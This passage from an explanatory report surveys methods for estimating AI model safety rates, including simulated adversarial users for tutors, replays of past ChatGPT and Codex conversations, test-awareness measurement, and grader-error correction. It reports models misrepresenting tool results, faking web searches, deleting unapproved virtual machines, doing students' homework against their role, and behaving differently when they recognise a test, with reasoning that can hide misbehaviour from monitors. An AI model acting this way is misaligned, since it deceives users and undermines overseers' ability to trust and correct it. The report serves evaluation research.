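The monitor sent back 16% of the simulated messages for revision. It rejects a message if it is too long or too formal, if the simulated user forgets a deadline mentioned earlier, or if the user assumes the tutor can do things the scenario doesn't allow. In one of its examples, a job candidate orders an AI interviewer to draft an answer for him to memorize. In the suggested revision, he says his mind has gone blank and asks for an example to follow.

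The monitor also flags it when a user with a complicated problem says thank you and leaves after one helpful reply. The simulated user's instructions specify that she won't be satisfied until she gets what she came for. Her persistence is therefore built into the test and isn't evidence of how long real students keep asking.

### The grid of user behaviours

The planner uses a grid of 64 cells to track what it has tested. The grid combines four things a user may want (finding information, processing it, getting help with a procedure, creating content) with four ways a user may pursue them (being sociable, establishing shared understanding, managing the system, managing the conversation) and the four principles. One cell, for example, covers conversations designed to test academic integrity in which students want something written for them and explain their circumstances.

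The behaviours come from *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025). The research team read 899 randomly sampled chatbot conversations, grouped what users asked for, and compared the groups with earlier research. The resulting classification has six broad modes, 14 strategies and 57 types of request, ranging from direct factual questions to asking the chatbot to try again. Shelby then labelled 294 new conversations, and all 1,247 user messages fitted the existing categories.

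Shelby and colleagues classify users' visible behavior, not their motives. Someone who asks for the capital of France may want to know the answer or may be testing whether the chatbot knows it. For the same reason, no category in the taxonomy means "deviation". A request to write out a solution is the same type whether it comes from a teacher preparing an answer key or a student who is cheating. It is a deviation only if it breaks a rule, so the grid needs the principles as a third dimension.

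The grid simplifies the taxonomy a good deal. It leaves out a strategy that covers abandoned messages, unintelligible ones and users talking to themselves. It also has no dimension for emotion or pressure, as the RoleFUZZER paper acknowledges, so a student's first request for the solution and her fifth can fall in the same cell.

### What the search found

The researchers tested Qwen3-32B, Gemma4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 in five roles: a tutor, a financial adviser, a job interviewer, a villain in a game and an agent that works in a company's customer database. All 15 campaigns reached at least 89% of the grid. When the researchers removed the grid and had the planner invent difficult users, the same number of conversations reached between 39% and 69%.

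That comparison favours the grid, since only one of the two methods was designed to fill it. But a measure that doesn't depend on the cells gave a similar result. The researchers sorted all the conversations for each role into 32 clusters by the meaning of the users' messages. The conversations covered 27 clusters on average with the grid and 19 without it, and those with the grid also produced 26% more types of failure.

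The table gives the percentage of conversations with at least one clear breach.

| Role and principle | Qwen3-32B | Gemma4-31B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tutor: academic integrity** | 83.6 | 27.8 | 40.8 |
| **Tutor: confidentiality** | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| **Villain: staying in character** | 4.0 | 19.7 | 73.0 |
| **Villain: respecting the player's safety signals** | 58.0 | 62.4 | 3.8 |

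Qwen's 83.6% seems to cover every completed tutoring conversation, because its published percentages for all four principles are consistent with a total of 226 conversations. By the seventh turn, however, only 48% of conversations contained a clear breach of the principle they were designed to test. So the student also got a solution in many conversations designed to test another principle, such as confidentiality. In 22% of conversations, Qwen breached the targeted principle in its first reply, so the student did not always need to persist.

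In one conversation, a student brought a calculus problem minutes before a quiz deadline. The tutor offered to "walk through" it with her and then did every step itself. The researchers suggest that a model trained to be helpful tends to do what the user wants when helpfulness conflicts with its role.

Models failed the villain role's specification in opposite ways. The villain has to stay menacing but also respond when the player uses an agreed word to signal discomfort. Qwen and Gemma often ignored the signal, while Claude often broke character. A single violation rate for the role would count these failures equally, although a disappointing villain does much less harm than one that ignores a distressed player.

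### Checking the simulated users and the judge

Four student volunteers checked a sample of 80 conversations. Of the simulated messages they rated, they found 87.1% acceptably natural for the character, 95.3% faithful to the user's role and 95.9% responsive to what the model had just said. These ratings show that a person could have written the messages. The researchers deliberately didn't ask whether the simulated users represented any real population.

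The volunteers also graded the models' replies. GPT-5-mini's three-level scores matched theirs 76.1% of the time, and the volunteers matched one another 77.0% of the time. Agreement on clear breaches was about 91% in both comparisons, but most replies followed the principle in question, so a judge that never reported a breach would also agree with people most of the time. Two other models regraded all the conversations and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 86% and 79% of its scores.

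Discarded conversations are another possible source of error. RoleFUZZER drops a conversation from the main results when the simulated user fails the monitor's check three times in a row. The published percentages imply that about 226 tutoring conversations were scored for Qwen, 198 for Gemma and 191 for Claude, out of 240 each. If the simulated user breaks role more often when the tutor keeps refusing, the discarded conversations are not a random sample, and the comparison between models is somewhat unfair.

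Human ratings are less favorable for whole scenarios than for single messages. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, had people rate 100 of their 904 test scenarios, with five raters for each. The scenarios averaged 4.35 out of 5 for clarity but only 3.86 for plausibility in real use, partly because some were deliberate attacks. The judge model's scores correlated well with human scores (0.84), but it rarely identified the same specific faults as people did, so a company could trust its scores more than its explanations.

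Petrova and Burden also save time by making some follow-up messages conditional. They may escalate only if the model has already shown weakness, so a model that resists at once faces no further pressure. Students, by contrast, often nag a tutor because it has refused.

### From search results to an observed-use rate

RoleFUZZER's percentages don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the planner writes every student's goal to conflict with a principle and returns to situations that have already caused failures. Even without these features, the test would cover rare behaviours as much as common ones. A figure of 83.6% is a good reason to fix the tutor, but it doesn't mean that the tutor does the homework for five in six students.

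The search doesn't estimate the full-adherence rate either, which would need simulated students who work from hints.

An evaluator could estimate the observed-use rate more closely by weighting each kind of message by how often real users send it, as Yu and colleagues did for refusal rates. RoleFUZZER records how often each kind of message leads to a violation, but the evaluator would still need the real frequencies. The invented example below uses four of the 16 combinations of what a student wants and how she tries to get it.

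| Kind of message | Simulated messages | Real messages | Replies with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asks for an explanation and chats** | 25% | 50% | 2% |
| **Asks how to do a step and checks her understanding** | 25% | 38% | 4% |
| **Asks for the method and complains about the last reply** | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| **Asks for a written solution and explains her deadline** | 25% | 2% | 50% |

The tutor breaks its rule in 19% of replies in the simulation. With the real frequencies, the estimate is 0.50 × 2% + 0.38 × 4% + 0.10 × 20% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 5.5%. Complaints about the last reply also become a higher priority than demands for a written solution, because they are five times as common and now account for more violations.

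This is a rate per reply, whereas most safety rates are per conversation. If violations were independent, a rate of 5.5% per reply would mean a violation in about 11% of conversations with two replies and 37% of those with eight. The rate per conversation therefore depends heavily on length, and the median conversation in each of Shelby and colleagues' samples had two user messages. Violations are also probably not independent, since some students get the solution immediately and others never do. Qwen had a 22% chance of breaching the targeted principle in its first reply. If that chance had applied to every later reply, 82% of conversations would have had a breach by the seventh turn, but only 48% did.

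The judge's errors also matter more here. In 13 cases, it reported a clear breach where the volunteers agreed that there was none, and in ten of these it had flagged a later reply for an earlier breach. These ten errors inflate the rate per reply but not the rate per conversation, which counts the breach only once.

As with written tests, weighting can't correct for test messages that are more likely to cause a violation than real messages of the same kind. RoleFUZZER's messages probably have this problem, because the planner chose situations that put pressure on the tutor. A simulated student who asks for an explanation may have a take-home exam due in an hour, while most real students who make the same request just want an explanation. Leaving out the variations on known failures would reduce the problem, but even the conversations based directly on example situations give the student a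 goal related to a principle.

The simulation must also include every kind of message that real students send, at the frequencies found among the tutor's own students. Shelby and colleagues sampled users of general-purpose chatbots, so a company would have to measure those frequencies by labeling student messages from its own tutor, with the same definitions the monitor uses.

Those frequencies could change with a new version of the tutor. An evaluator can avoid this problem by weighting only students' starting situations, such as the subject, the deadline and the first message, and letting the simulation produce the rest. The estimate then depends on whether simulated students react to bad hints as real ones do.

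### Simulated and real users on the same tasks

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) described direct comparisons between simulated and human users as scarce. Two larger comparisons followed in 2026, both using τ-bench, a customer-service test in which an agent with access to a company's database has to change a flight booking or process a return. A language model normally plays the customer.

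Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced that model with 451 people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. The people worked through the same 165 tasks as 31 simulated users, with GPT-5.2 as the agent in every conversation. The table compares the people's messages with those of one simulated user.

| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | 29.0% | 1.0% |
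| **Polite** | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| **Expressing uncertainty** | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| **Changing approach** | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give more information at once. One might open with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a person would write that she needs help with a return. When things went badly, simulated customers were less likely than people to complain and more likely to politely suggest trying something else. The evidence for this last difference is weaker, because the researchers counted certain words and phrases in all messages and didn't check whether the agent had just made a mistake.

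The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played users, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful ones. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". They combined six measures of similarity to people into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulated user scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users.

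The people in this study were also role-playing, with a written task and no money at stake. Simulated users could therefore differ more from customers who have really lost a booking than from these participants.

In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that tests with simulated users can both overstate and understate an agent's success with real people. They chose 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often GPT-4o had succeeded as the agent in five runs with a simulated customer. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then did the same tasks with the same agent. With American participants, it succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the simulated average, which the choice of tasks had fixed at 50%. But at individual difficulty levels, the two success rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points.

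On the hardest tasks, the agent had failed all five runs with simulated customers, but it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Part of this gap probably comes from choosing tasks based on those failures, because an agent that fails five times in a row has often been unlucky and would do better in another five runs. That can't explain the drop on moderately difficult tasks, from 60% success with simulated customers to 39.0% with people.

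The simulation was also a better substitute for some people than for others. Among Americans, the average difference was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second.

Seshadri and colleagues then read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers to see who had caused each failure. They blamed the user alone in 62.2% of the conversations with people and 40.0% of the simulated ones. People misunderstood their instructions or followed only some of them. A company that relied on the simulation would spend too much time correcting the agent's mistakes and too little preparing it for confused customers.

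Two further comparisons concern what users do when they don't get their way. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real purchase outcomes and found that the simulation failed to reproduce the loss of interest in the specific customers who had lost it. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) had models write the user's next message in real conversations. How much real users pushed back depended on whether the assistant had challenged or endorsed their opinion. The study's main GPT model varied its pushback much less and tended to repeat its request, although another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users.

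The two τ-bench studies measured completed tasks, not violations, so it is hard to say what these findings mean for guardrails. Cooperative customers make an agent look more capable. A simulated student could make a tutor look safer than it is if she is instructed to accept the first hint, or less safe if she is instructed never to give up, because a real student would eventually stop and give the tutor fewer chances to fail.

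### Attempts to make simulated users more realistic

The easiest correction is to change those instructions. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini about the differences they had found and instructed it to behave more like a person. On 50 tasks, some features of its messages improved, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its effect on the agent's success rate became less realistic. Seshadri and colleagues told simulated customers to be less polite, which reduced the error for some of the groups the simulation had represented worst.

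Instructions to a simulated user work better when they address the cause of its difference from real users. The main GPT model in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* disputed the assistant's claims mostly when those claims were wrong, and it corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Showing it real examples didn't help, but limiting what it was supposed to know restored the effect of being challenged. A simulated student has the same problem if the model playing her can solve the equation, because she will notice a wrong hint that a real student would copy down.

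Another approach is to train a model specifically to play users. *TRACER* (2026) reports that human judges thought simulated customers gave too much information at once in 78% to 87% of the samples from general-purpose Gemini and Doubao models. The specially trained model mostly avoided this, and only 3.0% of its samples seemed to lack human imperfections such as typing errors.

Assistants can also do worse with models specially trained to simulate users. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, interprets this as exposing weaknesses that cooperative users had hidden. Zhou and colleagues are more sceptical. The agent they tested did worse with all four specially trained models than with people, but these models also resembled people less than most of the general-purpose ones did. One of them sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A low success rate isn't evidence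 of realism by itself, because the simulated customer may just have been incompetent.

The same problem can affect successful conversations. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that simulated customers violated their own instructions in nearly a quarter of the conversations in which the agent succeeded. Automatic measures of realism are a weak safeguard. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested such measures on deliberately introduced flaws, and found that a score for fidelity to the user's character was no better than chance at detecting a bias in favour of the agent. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) warns that one of its own scores shows only whether a simulated user avoids the typical faults of an earlier one, not whether it is indistinguishable from a person.

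Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and level of difficulty. A company could then check whether its tutors rank the same with real students as with simulated ones. Seshadri and colleagues found that the size of the gap between simulated and real users depended on both the tasks and the users, and that the gap had the opposite sign on the hardest tasks. Their findings suggest that measuring the gap once and subtracting it from every later result would give wrong answers whenever the tasks or the students changed.

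## Replaying past conversations with a new model

A company whose AI tutor is already in use can test a new model on real students' past conversations instead of inventing students. These conversations include vague questions, repeated requests and mentions of quarrels with sisters. Before switching models, the company can remove the old model's reply from each conversation and have the new model answer instead. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested it on ChatGPT by comparing its forecasts with what new models did after release.

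### How a replay works

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
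4. Fix a set of grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and calculate the share of replies that contain it. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the forecasts.

Suppose a student asked the old tutor for a hint, complained that the hint made no sense, and then demanded the answer. If the sample includes her third message, the new model receives the whole exchange through that message and has to write the next reply.

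A replay is unusual among safety tests because its last step can show that the forecast was wrong. Williams and colleagues check whether they missed any important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the direction they forecast, and how close the forecast was. These checks compare one set of grader labels with another, so a forecast can look accurate even if the grader makes the same mistakes before and after release. Correcting for those mistakes is a separate problem that also arises in live monitoring.

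### What a replay keeps and loses

Someone writing a test has to decide how many messages should come from impatient students. A replay takes that proportion and the students' wording from real use. It also includes kinds of deviation that a test writer might not have thought of.

However, the students in a replayed conversation were reacting to the old model, not the new one. For example, the earlier update to model B raised the observed-use rate because it annoyed more students into pressing for solutions. Replaying conversations from before the update would have predicted no change, because those students had not yet been annoyed. A replay can also overestimate the rate. If the new tutor gives much better hints, the replay still includes demands that the old tutor's bad hints provoked.

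The new model also has to continue a conversation it didn't write. If the old tutor had already solved half of the problem, the new one might finish it to stay consistent, even though it would never have started solving it itself.

An evaluator could continue the replay with a simulated student, but would then have to ask again whether the simulation behaves like a real student. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement, though they give no figures.

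A replay estimates the observed-use rate per reply. It can't estimate the full-adherence rate, because it doesn't show what deviating users would have typed if they had adhered. Williams and colleagues also didn't label users' conduct, so their results don't show how much of the misbehaviour resulted from deviation.

### The ChatGPT study

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of them were with GPT-5.4. The researchers automatically removed account details and other identifying information before the analysis.

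The study covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern what the model writes, such as harassment, help with violent crime or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task or presenting uncertain information as certain. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last reply in each conversation, but when grading the second group, it could also read the model's reasoning.

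The sample covers only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, OpenAI employees, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. It also excludes the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models, so the results don't cover a tutor built that way. People who keep their data private may ask for different things, so the sample could understate or overstate misbehaviour across all users.

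Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two simpler methods. One assumes that each category's failure rate will stay the same as the previous model's. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a test made up of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI reports the test's results in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The test covers only nine of the 20 categories, and its failure rates are far higher than those in ordinary use because the conversations were chosen for their difficulty. To forecast rates in ordinary use from test results, the researchers fitted a line for each category relating the two rates across earlier models.

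### How accurate the forecasts were

The table gives the number of incidents per 100,000 replies for seven of the 20 categories.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fabricated facts** | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| **Lying about tools** | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| **Disallowed sexual content** | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| **Harassment** | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
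| **Hate** | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| **Calculator hacking** | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| **Extremism** | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The method's most accurate forecast was for lying about tools, which means misreporting what a tool did or inventing its results. This became about three times as common with GPT-5.4, almost exactly as forecast. The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The replay suggested that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Forecasts were also too low for eight of the 11 kinds of disallowed content. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a company might release a model that it would otherwise have held back.

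Williams and colleagues emphasize large changes, which they define as at least 1.5-fold. Over three releases, there were 13 such changes in the categories that Challenging Prompts covers. The replay forecast the right direction for 12 of them (92%), compared with seven for Challenging Prompts (54%). Three of the six that Challenging Prompts missed were for extremism, where it predicted no change because no model gave an unsafe reply to any test prompt. On the other ten, the replay was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven times. Of the 14 smaller changes, Challenging Prompts got nine right and the replay eight. The replay is probably better at detecting large changes, but 13 cases are too few to show by how much.

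Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios instead of differences. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some of these behaviours are about a hundred times as common as others and any method that reflects this will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error was about the same for both methods, a factor of 1.5.

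The formal test likewise found no overall gain from the replay over reusing the previous model's rates (p = 0.66). It scored each forecast by the probability that forecast gave to the incidents that occurred. The replay scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. That average depended heavily on a few categories, and leaving out calculator hacking would have made the two methods nearly equal.

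Unlike reusing old rates, the replay can predict a change, though averages can hide this advantage. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, the replay's prediction was closer than the old rate in eight. Among the other nine, it was closer in only three. A company can't choose the better method for each category this way before release, because it doesn't yet know which rates will change.

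The replay compared more favourably with Challenging Prompts, giving better estimates in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). However, the p-value changed twice, and Williams and colleagues say the final value should not count as confirmation. Their first forecasts, registered in March 2026, gave p = 0.13. They then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts in April, after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results, and these gave p = 0.006. After looking, they found two errors in the data for the simpler methods. Correcting them made the simpler methods look better and raised the p-value to 0.047.

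### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because conversations have changed since the sample or because the replay doesn't reproduce the live product. To separate the two causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Let r(5.4 → 5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from GPT-5.2, r(5.4 → 5.4) the rate when it answers its own, and r(5.4) its rate in real use. Then

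**r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]**

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of changed conversations, and the second measures the effect of the replay environment. Suppose a behaviour occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies in real use, 20 times when the model replays its own conversations, and 30 times when it replays older ones. The environment halves the rate and the older conversations raise it by half, so the forecast is 0.75 times the true rate. Because the two errors partly cancel, the forecast's accuracy overstates how reliable the method is.

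The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem, since fixed, was software that generated replies differently from the live product. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search today may not return what it returned last month.

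This result also helps to answer the objection that nobody in a replayed conversation reacts to the new model. GPT-5.4's own conversations contain users' reactions to GPT-5.4. If those reactions had changed its behaviour greatly, replaying its own conversations would have given very different rates from replaying GPT-5.2's. The differences were moderate, although a factor of 2.5 is larger than many of the changes the method is supposed to detect. The two models were also successive versions of the same product. A tutor that started speaking aloud or refusing to check answers could change students' behaviour much more, and the researchers warn against applying their result to such cases.

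The choice of weeks matters too. In the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week for the same model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes to the system prompt. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but they now think the most recent conversations might give better forecasts. For a school tutor, though, the most recent conversations before a September release would come from the summer holidays and might not represent use during term.

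### New and rare failures

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers replayed GPT-5's conversations with GPT-5.1, their automated search found it, so the method can reveal behaviour that the old model never showed. But they already knew about the problem when they ran the search, and calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1, so the result is weak evidence that the search would find something subtler.

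Replaying past conversations can't reliably detect very rare failures. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the limit in its experiments at about one incident in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Missing such a failure hardly matters if the fault is minor, but even one incident could be too many if the model gives instructions that help someone build a weapon.

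An evaluator can extend the limit by replaying a larger share of the conversations where failures are likely. For example, the company could replay every conversation in which a student demands the answer but only one in 50 of the others, and count each of those 50 times. This helps only if the evaluator can predict where failures are likely, and an unexpected failure among the others, counted 50 times, would make the estimate very noisy.

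Old conversations also contain only the attacks that people tried on the old model, and attackers will try new ones once they learn what works on its successor. OpenAI therefore recommends using replay in addition to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model.

### Whether models recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. To measure this ability in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues had separate copies of the model classify each conversation as real use or a test, and search the original model's reasoning for signs that it recognized a test. The traditional tests included attempts to provoke scheming, programming tasks and a mathematics competition.

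| Share of samples | Real conversations | Replays | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classified as a test when asked** | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| **Reasoning mentions being in an alignment test** | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| **Reasoning about grading or oversight** | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

Replays look like real conversations on all three measures, as expected, since real people wrote the user's side. The figures near 100% need more careful interpretation, because the classifier seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". They show that a model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it does so unprompted. In the mathematics and programming tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test, even though the classifier identified nearly all of them as tests. The comparison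 also leaves out Challenging Prompts, which comes from real conversations and might have looked much less like a test.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how a safety result can mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. The differential is the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in contexts like ordinary use. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the developer's limit is 10%, so the model appears to pass. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the model schemes 25% of the time in use. Running the same test more often would only measure the 5% more precisely. Averaging over both contexts would not reveal the problem either, because a model that misbehaves half the time in both has the same average as one that always misbehaves in use and never in tests.

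Some evidence suggests that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being in a test made it act covertly more often. They also cite work by Anthropic that found signs of recognition in models' internal representations on about 26% of problems from a programming test, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. Searching only a model's written reasoning can therefore miss some recognition. But recognition need not make a model look safer, since a model that is treating its environment as a toy may be careless because nothing real seems to be at stake.

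Much of a tutor's ordinary traffic looks like a test of the model. Many of the real ChatGPT conversations that the classifier mistook for tests were requests for help with school assignments. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, it may also be more careful with homework, so a written test of a tutor could be less misleading than one of a chatbot that gives relationship advice.

### Replaying agents

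Replay is harder when the model can use tools. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls during one task, and their results can depend on files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the company is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex with GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of each. GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses. It could read the original record, run commands in a copy of the code as it was at the time, search a database of past tool calls, and look up information on network services without changing anything. The original record also allowed it to reproduce failures such as a broken connection, which often cause agents to misbehave.

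To test realism, the researchers gave a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help and 49.5% when it had all four kinds of help, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to its real rates. These are good results, but the realism test used only one judge, and a plausible tool response can still be wrong. For example, the simulator may invent a file that the agent then deletes.

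OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares replay results with actual use. Replays of internal coding tasks suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would be more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI's monitoring of actual internal use found an increase of similar size. In one real case, a user authorized the agent to delete three virtual machines, but the agent could not find them and deleted data on three others instead.

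OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 replayed tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a 53% fall that is too large to attribute to chance. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced the original traffic, so the 0.76% figure isn't directly comparable. Still, replays of agents seem easier to recognise than replays of chats.

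When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. Awareness that shows in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unspoken awareness might explain some of it. The monitor may also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, because it relied on the models' reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. Astra did better in several other alignment tests, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

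### WildChat and public replays

Only the company that holds private conversations has access to them, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, the public collection that Yu and colleagues used to weight refusal rates. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to have their transcripts released.

The researchers replaced the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations with replies from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average forecast from these conversations was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. They are useful for a first look at a model, but not for deciding whether a small change has made it safer.

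Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for the deception-related categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used five models and also found a small average loss of accuracy. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell that the model had doubts.

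Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large for six categories of behaviour involving tools or long tasks as for the other categories. WildChat contains few conversations of this kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. A replay of WildChat will therefore miss most deviation that develops slowly, such as a student losing patience over an hour.

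Public conversations allow comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 look for any misbehaviour in the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating difficult test conversations, and the two methods ranked them almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal how models behave when the stakes are high or because both methods mostly measure general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the grading with o3 barely changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out the bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

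### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI now publishes some of these forecasts before the outcomes are known. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, it forecast 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000. It also expected disallowed sexual content to rise by about 40% compared with GPT-5.5, and unsafe replies about mental health to fall by about 40%. These changes were statistically significant, but the test was lenient and did not correct for the number of categories, so one or more could be due to chance.

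The replay software has apparently improved. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. These figures measure only the error from the replay environment, so forecasts for a new model could have larger errors.

Frequent improvements to the software have also made the forecasts harder to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave estimates from replayed GPT-5.4 conversations, but by July the company had changed its method so much that it could no longer compare those estimates fairly with GPT-5.5's actual rates. It says it will prioritize such comparisons in future. A simple solution would be to keep a copy of the old software and graders until the comparison is complete.

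OpenAI has a commercial interest in the results. It developed the method, chose the categories, built the graders and tested its own models. The study is more credible because OpenAI registered its forecasts in advance and published the unflattering ones. But outsiders can repeat only the WildChat replays, because checking a forecast of ChatGPT's behaviour requires ChatGPT's private conversations. Another developer could test the method on its own traffic, as Williams and colleagues encourage. The operator of an AI tutor could do the same if enough students agreed to the use of their conversations.

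## Measuring safety in live use

After release, the company can estimate the observed-use rate directly, without having to predict how students will react to its tutor. It can draw a random sample of recent conversations, have a grader label each one, correct the result for the grader's mistakes and report the uncertainty in the estimate.

When violations are rare, a sample large enough to contain some of them is too large for people to read. A model usually grades the sample instead, and its false alarms can outnumber the real violations.

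### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The formula for a judge's mistakes in attack tests applies here too. Its TPR is also called sensitivity, the share of violations that the grader flags. Specificity is 1 − FPR, the share of acceptable conversations that the grader leaves unflagged. If q is the share of all conversations flagged, solving for the true violation rate p gives the correction:

**p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

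Suppose 0.1% of the tutor's conversations contain a violation, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million conversations, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Violation** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **No violation** | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| **Total** | 1,899 | 998,101 | 1,000,000 |

The grader flags about 0.19% of conversations, nearly twice the true rate, and only 47% of its flags are correct. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.001899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.1%.

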